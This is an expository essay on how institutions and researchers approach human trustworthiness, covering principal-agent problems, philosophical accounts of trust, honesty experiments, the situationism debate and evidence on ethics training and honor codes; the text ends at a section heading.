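# How human societies make individuals trustworthy

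## What does it take to make a person trustworthy?

A trustworthy person is disposed to do what others rely on them to do, even when betrayal would be profitable and might go unnoticed. Every society needs a good deal of trustworthiness because nobody can personally guard everything they own or care about. People entrust their money, secrets, health and children to others, some of whom could profit from abusing that trust. Employers, armies, churches and governments have developed many ways to prevent this abuse, including investigating candidates, administering oaths, drilling recruits, paying people well, inspecting the books, punishing thieves and dividing authority between offices.

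A tennis club with four hundred members has the same problem on a small scale. The members elect a treasurer, and the bank honours cheques on her signature alone. Economists call the club the principal, because it delegates a task, and the treasurer the agent, because she carries out the task on the club's behalf. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Stephen Ross (1973) counted this relationship among the oldest and most common codified relationships between people. His examples include employer and employee, and the state and the governed.

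The risk comes from what the members cannot see. They see the balance at the annual meeting, but not whether the £600 cheque to a roofer bought £600 worth of work, or whether the roofer is the treasurer's cousin. Economists call conduct by an agent that the principal cannot observe hidden action, and they call the resulting problem moral hazard. A separate problem, hidden information, exists before the treasurer takes the post. She knows whether she has gambling debts and why she left her last job, and the members may know neither. Economists call it adverse selection when this kind of ignorance leads to a poor choice of agent. The club has reason to worry about it, since an unpaid post with sole control of a bank account might attract a thief as readily as a public-spirited accountant.

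The terms "hidden action" and "hidden information" go back to Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), and the distinction is useful because the two problems need different checks. Looking at the receipts every month would reduce hidden action but wouldn't tell the members about her debts. A credit check would reveal the debts but wouldn't reduce hidden action.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

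Trust is the willingness to depend on someone who could betray that dependence. When a group has a treasurer, trust is the members' attitude toward her, while trustworthiness is a property of the treasurer herself. The two often don't match. A treasurer who embezzles needs the members to trust her, and members may suspect an honest treasurer for years. Persuading the members to trust more, without changing the treasurer, therefore mainly makes theft easier.

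Trustworthiness requires more than reliability. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but they could hardly have complained of betrayal. In her other example, shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves may keep buying food there because they count on new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They rely on other people's fear but no longer trust those people. On Baier's account, a person who trusts also depends on the other's good will, and accepts that the other could harm her but does not expect it.

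The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, starts from self-interest. Suppose the treasurer values her dealings with the members, who are her neighbours, her customers and her doubles partners. She would lose those relationships if she cheated them, so she has her own reason to look after their interests. In Hardin's phrase, she encapsulates their interests in her own. He claims only that such a person has a strong interest in honouring their trust, not that she will never cheat. He accepts that moral commitment or character makes some people trustworthy, but he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common.

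Both accounts have met serious objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* challenges Hardin's with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants them around to fantasize about. His interest in keeping them makes him dependable, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew the reason. The tennis club raises a simpler problem. In the week before the treasurer emigrates, she still holds the chequebook, but the relationship has little future value to her, so Hardin's account gives her little reason to be honest.

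Explaining trustworthiness by good will has its own problems. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel much toward them, and a person full of good will can still let others down. Baier herself gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. A treasurer who moves her club's reserves into her favourite shares, hoping to enrich the members, makes the same mistake.

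Some philosophers therefore don't require a particular motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley holds that a trustworthy person has a commitment and keeps it, for whatever reason. Margaret Urban Walker accepts even fear of penalties as a trustworthy person's motive. Hawley's view has a counterexample too. After his ship sank, an enlisted sailor struggling in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty.

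For anyone designing an institution, the main question is how people will behave when the incentives lapse. If Hardin is right, institutions can make people trustworthy by making relationships long and worth keeping. Baier's view implies that this policy produces steady conduct in people whose attitude to others may not have changed, and that the difference will show when they leave. People can be disposed to keep faith even when betrayal would benefit them and might go unseen, whether from affection, principle or habit. A treasurer who is honest only while an auditor sits beside her lacks that disposition, but she is reliable, which is enough for many purposes.

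### Three groups of tools

An organization that wants honest conduct can choose different people, change what its people want, or change what pays.

Choosing people means vetting them, that is, investigating them before, and sometimes after, they receive access to something valuable or secret. The club, for example, asks for references and looks up old court judgments. Vetting is meant to uncover hidden information about the candidate, not to change her.

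Training, oaths and building loyalty are ways to change what a person wants. They are meant to instil an internalized norm, a rule that a person follows because breaking it feels wrong, whether or not anyone is watching. If the treasurer would feel sick at writing herself a cheque, the members can worry much less about what they cannot see.

The largest group of methods changes the consequences of a club treasurer's actions without trying to change what she wants. A salary gives her something to lose. Monitoring makes theft more likely to be discovered, and the threat of punishment deters her by making discovery worse for her. Through her reputation, other clubs that might have elected her learn what she did. Dividing power limits her opportunity to steal. Under separation of duties, one officer writes the cheques and another checks them against the bank statement, so neither can both commit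 and conceal a theft.

No one group of methods is enough. Vetting relies on a person's record, and a first-time embezzler has no earlier embezzlement to find. Circumstances also change, so a treasurer whose finances were sound when she was elected may be deep in debt three years later.

Changing people's incentives goes further, and economists have used formal models to work out how far it can make a purely self-interested person behave well. But incentives that rely on inspection need an auditor, who can also act unobserved. Collusion, or secret cooperation between people meant to check one another, defeats divided power. If the second signatory is the treasurer's husband, for example, the second signature may add no protection. So somewhere up the chain, there has to be someone who behaves well without being watched.

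Removing people's opportunity to do harm also limits how much they can help. Baier points out that the people who look after something are best placed to damage it, because helping and harming take the same access. A treasurer with no authority to sign anything can't steal the money, but she can't pay the electricity bill either.

Keeping people trustworthy is harder in a large society. Hardin, following David Hume, argues that a small society can keep order with few formal institutions because everyone watches everyone else and news of a theft soon spreads. When most people are strangers, this no longer works, and they need a government to enforce their promises. Large sums of money strain even good relationships. Hardin asks whom anyone would trust to pay for a house in monthly installments over twenty years if no court would enforce the payments.

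The great advantage of norms is that they affect conduct that inspectors miss, but a principal can't check whether someone has internalized them, since a dishonest person can recite an oath as fluently as anyone. So a club that has sent its treasurer on an ethics course would still be wise to have someone else open the bank statements.

The groups can also interfere with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past a certain point, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. Monitoring could also change how the other person behaves. A treasurer who must account for every postage stamp, for example, could come to see honesty as the committee's responsibility. Economists and psychologists call it crowding out when payment, control or fines weaken a person's own motive to behave well. Finding out how often this happens requires a way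 to measure honesty.

### How researchers measure honesty and trust

People who cheat competently leave little evidence. The website *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which documents results from honesty experiments, gives the example of a shopkeeper reporting her income to the tax authorities. Nobody can tell how much she lies without knowing what she earned.

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) got around this by asking students in Zurich to roll a six-sided die in private and type in the first number they rolled. Students earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing couldn't prove that a student had lied.

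No single report can expose a liar, since a student who types 5 may well have rolled a 5. Lying shows only across a group, because honest reports would include each number about one time in six. Suppose 600 people take part. About 100 will roll a six, so if only 40 report one, about 60 have lied. Nobody gains money by inventing a six, so the 40 are presumably honest. Since honest people roll a six one time in six, there are about 240 honest participants in total, or 40% of the group. Among the Zurich students, an estimated 39% were fully honest, and about 20% lied to the fullest extent possible.

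Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi acknowledge some of the method's limits, warning that honesty depends on the situation and that readers should treat the absolute numbers with care. The top prize was worth about four dollars, and tripling it in one version still left it small. When they changed the procedure so that they could not link even the reported number to a student, lying rose slightly, which suggests that a little of the honesty came from wanting to appear honest. More important here, nobody had entrusted these students with anything. Lying about a die roll is dishonest, but it is quite different from robbing four hundred people who elected you. And because the task detects lying only across a group, an employer can't use it to decide which applicant to turn away.

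The trust game comes closer to betrayal. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) paired strangers anonymously and gave each of them $10. The first player could send any part of her $10 to the second. The experimenter tripled whatever she sent, and the second player then chose how much, if any, to return.

If the first player sends $6 of her $10, the amount is tripled to $18, and the second player then has $28. If he returns $9, she finishes with $13 and he with $19, so both have gained. If he keeps everything, she finishes with $4 and he with $28. A second player who cares only about money keeps everything, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing, which leaves both with their original $10. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

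Real players did not act purely selfishly. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook page on the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average was $5.16. On average, first players got back about fifty cents less than they had sent, but the amounts returned varied widely. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partners had sent.

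Those last twelve are hard to explain if all trustworthiness comes from encapsulated interest. Berg and colleagues designed the game to exclude reputation, binding contracts and punishment, and the players had no relationship to preserve. The stakes were small, though, and Hardin never said that his account covered every case.

The amount of money returned may also not measure trustworthiness at all, because the second player may simply be generous. Researchers can test this by comparing him with a player who receives a similar windfall automatically, without anyone having chosen to trust him. In an earlier experiment, the economist James Cox found that players who received the money automatically returned less. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the comparison and found no significant difference, so at least some of what looks like trustworthiness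 in the game could be generosity.

Trust game results also depend on how the experiment is run. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 versions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants. The amount sent varied with whether players faced a simulated partner and whether payment was random, and the amount returned varied with how much the experimenter multiplied the money. The result of one trust game is therefore a poor guide to how trustworthy a population is.

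Surveys are cheaper and reach far more people. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether "most people" can be trusted or "you can't be too careful in dealing with ..." The question is meant to measure generalized trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be relied on. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) reports that about 40% of respondents chose the trusting answer up to the mid-1990s.

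They also explain why the answers are hard to interpret. One respondent may take "most people" to mean her neighbours and another the whole country. Even if they have the same people in mind, they may mean different things by trust, or one may be better at bringing out good behaviour in others. Some people won't answer truthfully. In an experiment at Harvard, students' answers to the standard questions predicted how much money they gave back better than how much they entrusted to a partner, even though the questions are about trusting others.

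Researchers cannot observe serious betrayals with any of these methods. The die roll does capture lies that nobody could detect, but only a few francs are at stake. To study embezzlement, bribery and espionage, researchers have to rely on audits and detected cases, which give an incomplete picture. Auditors who pick accounts at random can estimate how common irregularities are, provided these show up in the books, which unrecorded cash sales may not. Auditors who follow tips learn about people someone already suspected. Files on convicted embezzlers and spies cover only those whom investigators caught, who may have been greedier, clumsier or unluckier than the rest.

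The number of betrayals detected depends on how many occur and on the chance of catching each one, which is usually unknown. If a bank catches ten thieves in a year, it had twenty if its controls catch half of all thieves, or a thousand if they catch one in a hundred. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because after the bank doubles its audit staff, recorded thefts may rise while actual theft falls.

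## Is honesty a stable trait or a product of the situation?

When people can lie for money without risk of exposure, they usually take much less than they could. In *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), the economists Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 studies covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. Most of the studies used private die rolls, like those in Zurich, or coin tosses. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, honest people would average about 50 cents and people who lied as much as possible would get $1, but participants averaged 62 cents. The results hardly changed as the potential gain rose from a few cents to $50.

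Those figures measure money, and the same total could come from many people lying a little or a few lying a lot. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) used more than 550 experiments, with about 44,000 choices, to estimate how many people lie. Roughly half lied in three kinds of task: 52% when reporting die rolls, 51% when advising another player which option paid better, and 48% when marking their own number puzzles. In coin-toss tasks, only 30% lied. The die-roll figure is an upper limit. The paper also found signs of publication bias, so the published results may not be typical of all the experiments researchers ran.

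*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, argues that such averages mostly reflect which experiments people happened to run. One team ran a study in 16 countries, with three versions in each, that offered a chocolate for reporting the right coin toss, and only 18% of participants lied. The pooled data include this study as 48 experiments. Counting it once would raise the coin-toss average from 30% to 35%. The die-roll studies include one with twelve Franciscan nuns, none of whom seems to have lied for gain. Gerlach and colleagues replied that they had never meant the averages as final answers, and that the gap remained after corrections, at 30% for coin tosses and 50% for die rolls.

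So there is no single rate of dishonesty. But in nearly every experiment some people lie and others don't, and the reason has long been disputed. One view is that the liars are less honest people, who would also lie on other days and in other situations. The other is that they are much like everyone else, and that a different task or a different day would have produced different liars.

### The argument against character

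The psychologist Walter Mischel gave the second view its modern form in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed studies that tried to predict what people would do in a particular situation from measures of their personality. The correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used this research against virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. Their argument, known as situationism, runs roughly as follows:

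1. If many people have honesty as a character trait, those people will act honestly across the wide range of situations that call for it.
2. When researchers watch the same people in different situations, their conduct is inconsistent, and details with little moral importance change what most of them do.
3. Therefore few people have honesty as a character trait of this kind.

Harman went furthest, suggesting in 1999 that character traits as people ordinarily think of them may not exist. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris accepted narrower traits, which he called local. A clerk might be dependably honest about the cash till but dependably dishonest about his expenses. On this view, an employer can still use the clerk's record to predict his behavior, but only in situations very similar to those it covers.

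A defender of virtue ethics can reject the first premise, since Aristotle thought full virtue was rare. That reply defends the theory but is little use to an organization, which has to recruit from the people available, so the second premise matters most to it.

### What the experiments found

The best direct evidence about honesty comes from American schoolchildren in the 1920s. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May described tests of what children knew about morality. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they reported what about 11,000 pupils did when they had a chance to cheat, lie or steal. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the pupils' answers, returned the originals with a key so that the children could mark their own work, and then checked the originals against the copies for improved answers. Other pupils had to put marks inside small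 circles with their eyes shut, which only a child who peeped could do really well. The researchers also gave children a puzzle with a coin in it, to see who kept the coin.

Cheating on one kind of test predicted cheating on another only weakly, with correlations of around 0.2. If half the pupils cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest on the first. When the two tests were nearly identical, such as copying from an answer key on both, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn specific habits of honesty rather than one general trait. Supervision mattered too. Time magazine reported that when instructors closely watched 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3% cheated anyway, and that the cheaters passed notes once the instructors left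 the room or stopped paying attention.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published first, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. In other versions, obedience fell to 40% when the victim sat in the same room and to about 21% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped, 37 of 40 did. Milgram recruited similar men throughout, so differences in character can't easily explain why obedience varied so much.

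John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) chose people who might be expected to help a stranger. They sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk, and each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were due right then and 10% of those who thought they were late. Students who were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan helped somewhat more often than the rest, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

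Later researchers have found serious problems with Milgram's account. The psychologist Gina Perry found from his recordings that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prompts, arguing with people who wanted to stop. Only a little over half of the participants later said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and when Perry and colleagues analysed these answers in 2020, they found that those who believed it were more likely to have stopped. This suggests that Milgram's headline figure of 65% overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But Jerry Burger's partial replication (2009) shows that the pressure to obey was real. Burger stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in a similar version of Milgram's experiment.

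The Stanford prison experiment has fared much worse. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or inmates in a mock prison in a university basement. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the guards were abusing the inmates by the second day, and the experiment ended on the sixth day instead of running for the planned two weeks. Zimbardo presented this as proof that the role of guard could make ordinary people cruel. Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) challenged that claim using the experiment's archives and interviews with 15 participants. Zimbardo's team had told the guards what sort of prison it wanted and supplied some of the rules, so the guards had not invented their regime unaided. In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* points to an 18-minute recording of a meeting in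 which the prison's "warden", David Jaffe, presses a reluctant guard, John Mark, to be tougher.

Critics have also asked in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* whether the study should remain in the scientific record. The experiment had no comparison group, so it never measured how much the role itself mattered. If the guards became cruel because people in charge encouraged them, that is still an effect of the situation, but Milgram had already tested that effect with far better controls.

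None of these famous adult experiments is really about honesty. Milgram's participants had agreed to help a scientist, and the seminarians who were running late had agreed to be somewhere. Darley and Batson thought that some of the students who hurried past were conflicted rather than callous. Someone who lets down a stranger in order to keep a commitment to someone else is a poor example of an untrustworthy person. Situationists who want to show that honesty in particular is inconsistent have to rely mainly on Hartshorne and May.

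### Averages predict better than single acts

Psychologists who believe in traits accept that single acts correlate weakly, but they don't think this shows that traits are weak. They argue that one act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one sum is a poor measure of a pupil's arithmetic. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that people's behaviour on one day was a poor predictor of their behaviour on another, but that their average over many days was a good predictor of their average over other days. Hartshorne and May had said much the same about their own data. They thought one test couldn't predict how a child would behave on another, but that ten tests could predict the child's average over ten similar ones.

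The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each act reflects a steady tendency plus everything particular to the occasion, such as fatigue, a friend's example or the look of the answer key. If two acts correlate at 0.2, the steady part accounts for 20% of the variation between people and the occasion for the other 80%. Averaging ten acts leaves the steady part alone and divides the occasional part by ten, from 0.8 to 0.08. The steady part is then 0.2 out of 0.28, or about 71% of what remains. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses this for any number of acts *k* with an average correlation *r*:

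reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With ten acts, the expected correlation between people's averages over those acts and their averages over another ten of the same kind is 10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.9 would require 36 acts.

But the same assumptions limit what anyone can predict about the next act. An average of ten past acts correlates with one new act at only about 0.38, and few employers have seen a candidate face ten real temptations. Even a perfect record of someone's whole life would raise the correlation to no more than 0.45. An employer who cares about thousands of small expense claims can use averages, since occasional lapses and occasional scruples balance out. A club worried about a single large theft, such as someone emptying its bank account, mostly can't.

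William Fleeson (2001) described traits in a way that fits both findings. Participants in his studies reported their current behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. The typical person's behaviour varied widely, and someone might be sociable at lunch and withdrawn by evening. Yet each person's average hardly changed during the study. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour, with a stable centre and a wide spread. Two treasurers could both be scrupulous on most days and careless on some, but differ reliably in how often they are careless. His evidence was self-reports of traits such as extraversion, so researchers had to establish separately that dishonesty follows the same pattern.

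### A personality trait that predicts cheating

The most promising candidate for a stable honesty trait is Honesty-Humility, one of six dimensions in the HEXACO personality model. People who score high describe themselves as sincere, fair, modest and uninterested in luxury. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) combined the raw data, 5,002 responses in total, from 16 studies in which people could falsely claim to have won a small prize in a game of chance.

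Heck and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for people who had won honestly, 26% of people were willing to lie. The figure was 38% for people one standard deviation below the average in Honesty-Humility and 15% for people one standard deviation above it. None of the other five HEXACO dimensions improved the prediction.

Some of the questions ask directly about stealing or cheating, which would make the result circular if it depended only on them. But the scales for modesty and for lack of greed also predicted cheating. The link was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the game, so people were probably not just trying to match their earlier answers. They had no job at stake when they filled in the questionnaire, so these studies don't show whether job applicants would answer as frankly.

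In a recent study of whether dishonesty is consistent, Isabel Thielmann and colleagues tested 1,916 people three times over up to three years. They varied the game, the size of the reward and its kind, sometimes offering escape from a boring task instead of money. In most cases, people's behavior was strongly consistent (University of Marburg, *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations*, 2024). *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) again confirmed the link with Honesty-Humility. Its sample was also 1,916 people, presumably the same ones, so it is not an independent replication.

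Doris could accept much of this, because he expects people to be consistent across similar situations, and all three tests let people lie privately and without risk at the expense of a research budget. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann says that earlier researchers found little consistency because they compared very different situations. The dispute has therefore narrowed to how different two situations can be before behavior in one stops predicting behavior in the other. A gap of three years and a change of reward don't seem to make them different enough, but these studies didn't test whether honesty in a coin toss predicts honesty with a company's accounts.

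A stable trait also needn't be visible from outside. Keller and Kiss (2025), in *Who cheats?*, compared adolescents' dishonesty with eight characteristics, including grades, social status, altruism and disruptive behaviour at school. According to HUN-REN KRTK (2024), a Hungarian research centre, they found no consistent pattern and concluded that young people's cheating is largely spontaneous. The eight characteristics did not include Honesty-Humility. Games of chance also measure dishonesty only roughly, and Heck and colleagues calculate that testing for small effects of personality takes at least 3,200 people. Still, the study does not support the idea that good marks or a good family are signs of an honest teenager.

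### Choosing people or changing situations

Situationists have shown that an organization can greatly change how its staff behave without replacing them. When Abeler and colleagues raised the chance of honestly drawing the winning result from 10% to 60% in their experiments, so that a false claim looked less suspicious, the share of liars rose by almost 30 percentage points. People lied less when a computer recorded the true result, even though the procedure protected their identity. Managers can apply this by making false claims look unusual and keeping records that someone could check.

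It doesn't follow that situations matter more than people. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the effects in several classic experiments, including Milgram's and Darley and Batson's, into correlations of about 0.4. That is not far above the 0.3 that Mischel had found disappointing for personality, even though the experimenters had chosen their situations to be powerful.

Trait researchers have shown that some people are more likely to cheat than others, and that the difference lasts for years. By Heck and colleagues' figures, replacing low scorers with high scorers would cut the share of people prepared to lie by more than half. About one in seven high scorers would still be willing to take money that wasn't theirs, and there would be no way to tell which ones.

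Outside the laboratory the two approaches are hard to separate, because people choose their situations. Joe and colleagues describe an experiment in which German students could roll a die in front of the experimenter, winning €2 for a particular number, or roll in private and win only €1. An honest student has no reason to prefer the second game, yet 47% chose it. Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, similarly found that half of their participants sought out chances to cheat and used them, while 40% didn't look for such chances and stayed honest when they met one. A job with an unguarded cash box may therefore attract a disproportionate number of thieves, and locking the box could discourage them from applying as well as protect the cash.

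## Do ethics education and compliance programs change conduct?

Besides selecting honest people and limiting their opportunities to steal, professions try to change the people they admit. A medical student learns pharmacology from lectures, but she learns how a doctor admits a mistake largely by watching older doctors do it. Sociologists call this professional socialization. If it works, she comes to think of herself as a doctor and internalizes the profession's rules.

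A written code sets out what the role requires, such as keeping patients' secrets. Licensing makes the code enforceable. Only licensed doctors may practise, so a regulator who strikes off a doctor takes away her livelihood and most of the value of her training. Expulsion matters less where offenders can find similar work elsewhere, as some American financial advisers with misconduct records do.

A profession uses all these tools at once, so it's hard to say which of them keeps its members honest. Long training also gives teachers years to notice unreliable people. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 doctors disciplined by American medical boards with 469 similar graduates who had not been disciplined. The disciplined doctors had three times the odds of having a record of unprofessional behaviour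 from medical school. Some of them had therefore shown a problem as students that their training didn't correct.

Socialization can also encourage misconduct. *Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine*, a comparison of three Scandinavian universities, raises the possibility that strong role models undo the effect of integrity training. For example, a doctoral student might take a course on authorship and then see her supervisor put his name on a paper he did not contribute to. She may follow his example because he has more influence over her career than the course does.

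### Knowing the rules, reasoning about them and following them

An ethics course could teach a trainee financial adviser which gifts she must refuse, or help her reason better about hard cases, such as a confused elderly client who insists on a risky investment. It could also lead her to sell fewer unsuitable products when the commission is high. Only this last effect is a change in conduct, and the other two don't guarantee it, since a fraudster may know the rules very well.

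Most evaluations measure knowledge or reasoning. In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues combined evaluations of ethics courses in the sciences, but they did not look at behaviour. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022) report in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* that the average effect was 0.78 standard deviations for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgment. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would outscore about 78% of untrained students on knowledge, but only about 60% on judgment.

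Katsarov and colleagues analysed 75 effects from 30 studies and looked at each type of outcome separately. Courses worked best when they involved learners emotionally in working out how to deal with problems. Teaching official standards helped people learn them, but courses that succeeded on other outcomes tended to leave the standards out. This is a concern for employers whose ethics training consists of going through the code of conduct. The analysis has a category called behaviour, but it includes planned behaviour and people's confidence in their own ability to act well.

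*Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications. Thirteen claimed that teaching improved behaviour and eight claimed that it couldn't. Most of the studies relied on self-reports, and only three publications mentioned observing anyone. A survey cited in the review shows the weakness of self-reports. In that survey, 93% of respondents believed they were honest and trustworthy, but 73% of the same people admitted having recently lied or cheated.

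In a stricter review of 31 studies for the medical research network Cochrane in 2016, Marusic, Wager and colleagues judged the effect of integrity training on research misconduct uncertain because the evidence was so poor. Even the gains in knowledge were minimal or short-lived, according to Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016). Training about plagiarism did somewhat better, especially when it included practical exercises and software that compares a text with existing ones. The improvement may partly reflect deterrence, because students who have seen such software at work know that it could catch them.

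The results for business ethics are similar. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programs and found minimal effects on perceptions, awareness and behaviour. *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know* (2017) found more encouraging results for focused workshops for professionals, but also considerable problems with the measures evaluators had used.

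### Studies of what people did afterwards

The strongest evidence that training can change serious conduct comes from a licensing exam for American investment advisers. In 2010 its designers reduced the share of the exam covering rules and ethics and increased the share covering technical material, so advisers who qualified before the change had needed to study more ethics. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, and found that those who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

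Kowaleski pointed out in Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) that researchers rarely see both someone's training and their later behaviour. This study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives and used records of misconduct instead of asking people how honest they were.

Kowaleski and colleagues think the older exam changed what advisers found acceptable, as well as teaching them which rules they might break by accident. Their evidence is that advisers who had passed it were more likely to leave employers that were experiencing scandals. These departures also predicted future scandals. In a statement from MIT Sloan, Sutherland suggests that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. Only the second effect would restrain an adviser who was sure nobody would find out.

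The date of an adviser's exam determined which version she took, so she could hardly choose it for its ethics content. But assignment wasn't random. Advisers who qualified earlier had more experience, and more of them had seen the financial crisis from inside the industry. Comparing colleagues in the same office doesn't remove those differences. The exam is also very different from an hour of compulsory slides, because candidates have to study for it and their careers depend on passing.

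Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, came closer to a controlled experiment, though on a less serious matter. They divided 1,332 philosophy students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

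Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, which makes the result more convincing. But the students also received $10 vouchers for one campus restaurant, and what they bought with them did not differ between the groups. Only about a third of the students used their vouchers, and in each group about 10% of those who did bought something vegetarian or vegan. The teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, so the students may have responded to them more than to the argument.

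The follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), used teaching assistants with varied diets and showed half the discussion groups a film with footage from factory farms. Students' opinions turned against factory-farmed meat about as much without the film as with it. But the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 37% in the film group and only from 50% to 47% in the other group, a drop that could easily be chance. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, too few to rule out a modest effect of argument alone.

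Such changes may not last, either. In a similar study of economics students by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% after a class on climate and health, but were back near their old level by the end of the academic year.

These students had also learned an argument that was new to some of them. An embezzler usually already knows that stealing is wrong, so being told so in a lecture gives him no reason to stop. Teaching is more likely to work with people who have misclassified what they do, such as a salesman who considers padding his expenses a perk.

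Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust found no sign that ethics professors, despite decades of skilled moral reasoning, behaved better than other professors. They compared the two groups on charitable giving, replying to students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and much else. In a survey they published in 2014, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, against 45% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. It's possible, though, that the ethicists would have behaved worse without their training.

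### Honor codes

Some American colleges try to make honesty part of student life through an honor code. Under a traditional code, students sign a pledge, take exams unsupervised and help run the tribunal that judges accused cheats. Some codes also require students to report one another. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges in 1990–91 and found that those at colleges with codes admitted to less cheating. They later reported that serious cheating on tests was typically a third to a half lower at colleges with codes, even though students there often had better opportunities to cheat.

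Students and colleges choose each other, which makes the effect of an honor code hard to isolate. An applicant who takes pride in her honesty may prefer a college with a code, but a cheat might like the unsupervised exams, just as many of the German students preferred to roll their die in private. Self-selection could therefore bias the comparison in either direction. Colleges with codes have also tended to be small and selective. McCabe and Treviño could allow for some of these differences but not for the applicants' characters, and no one can assign students to colleges at random.

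The surveys have another weakness, which is that a student who has signed a pledge has an extra reason to hide cheating. Honor codes also don't prevent all cheating. West Point cadets promise not to lie, cheat, steal or tolerate those who do, but in 2020 the academy accused 73 of them of cheating on a remote calculus exam.

McCabe and Treviño found that the best predictor of a student's cheating was how much she thought other students cheated. If so, a pledge may matter less than what new students see around them, and a code that everyone ignores could be worse than having no code, because each student learns that the others don't take it seriously.

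### Does banking make people dishonest?

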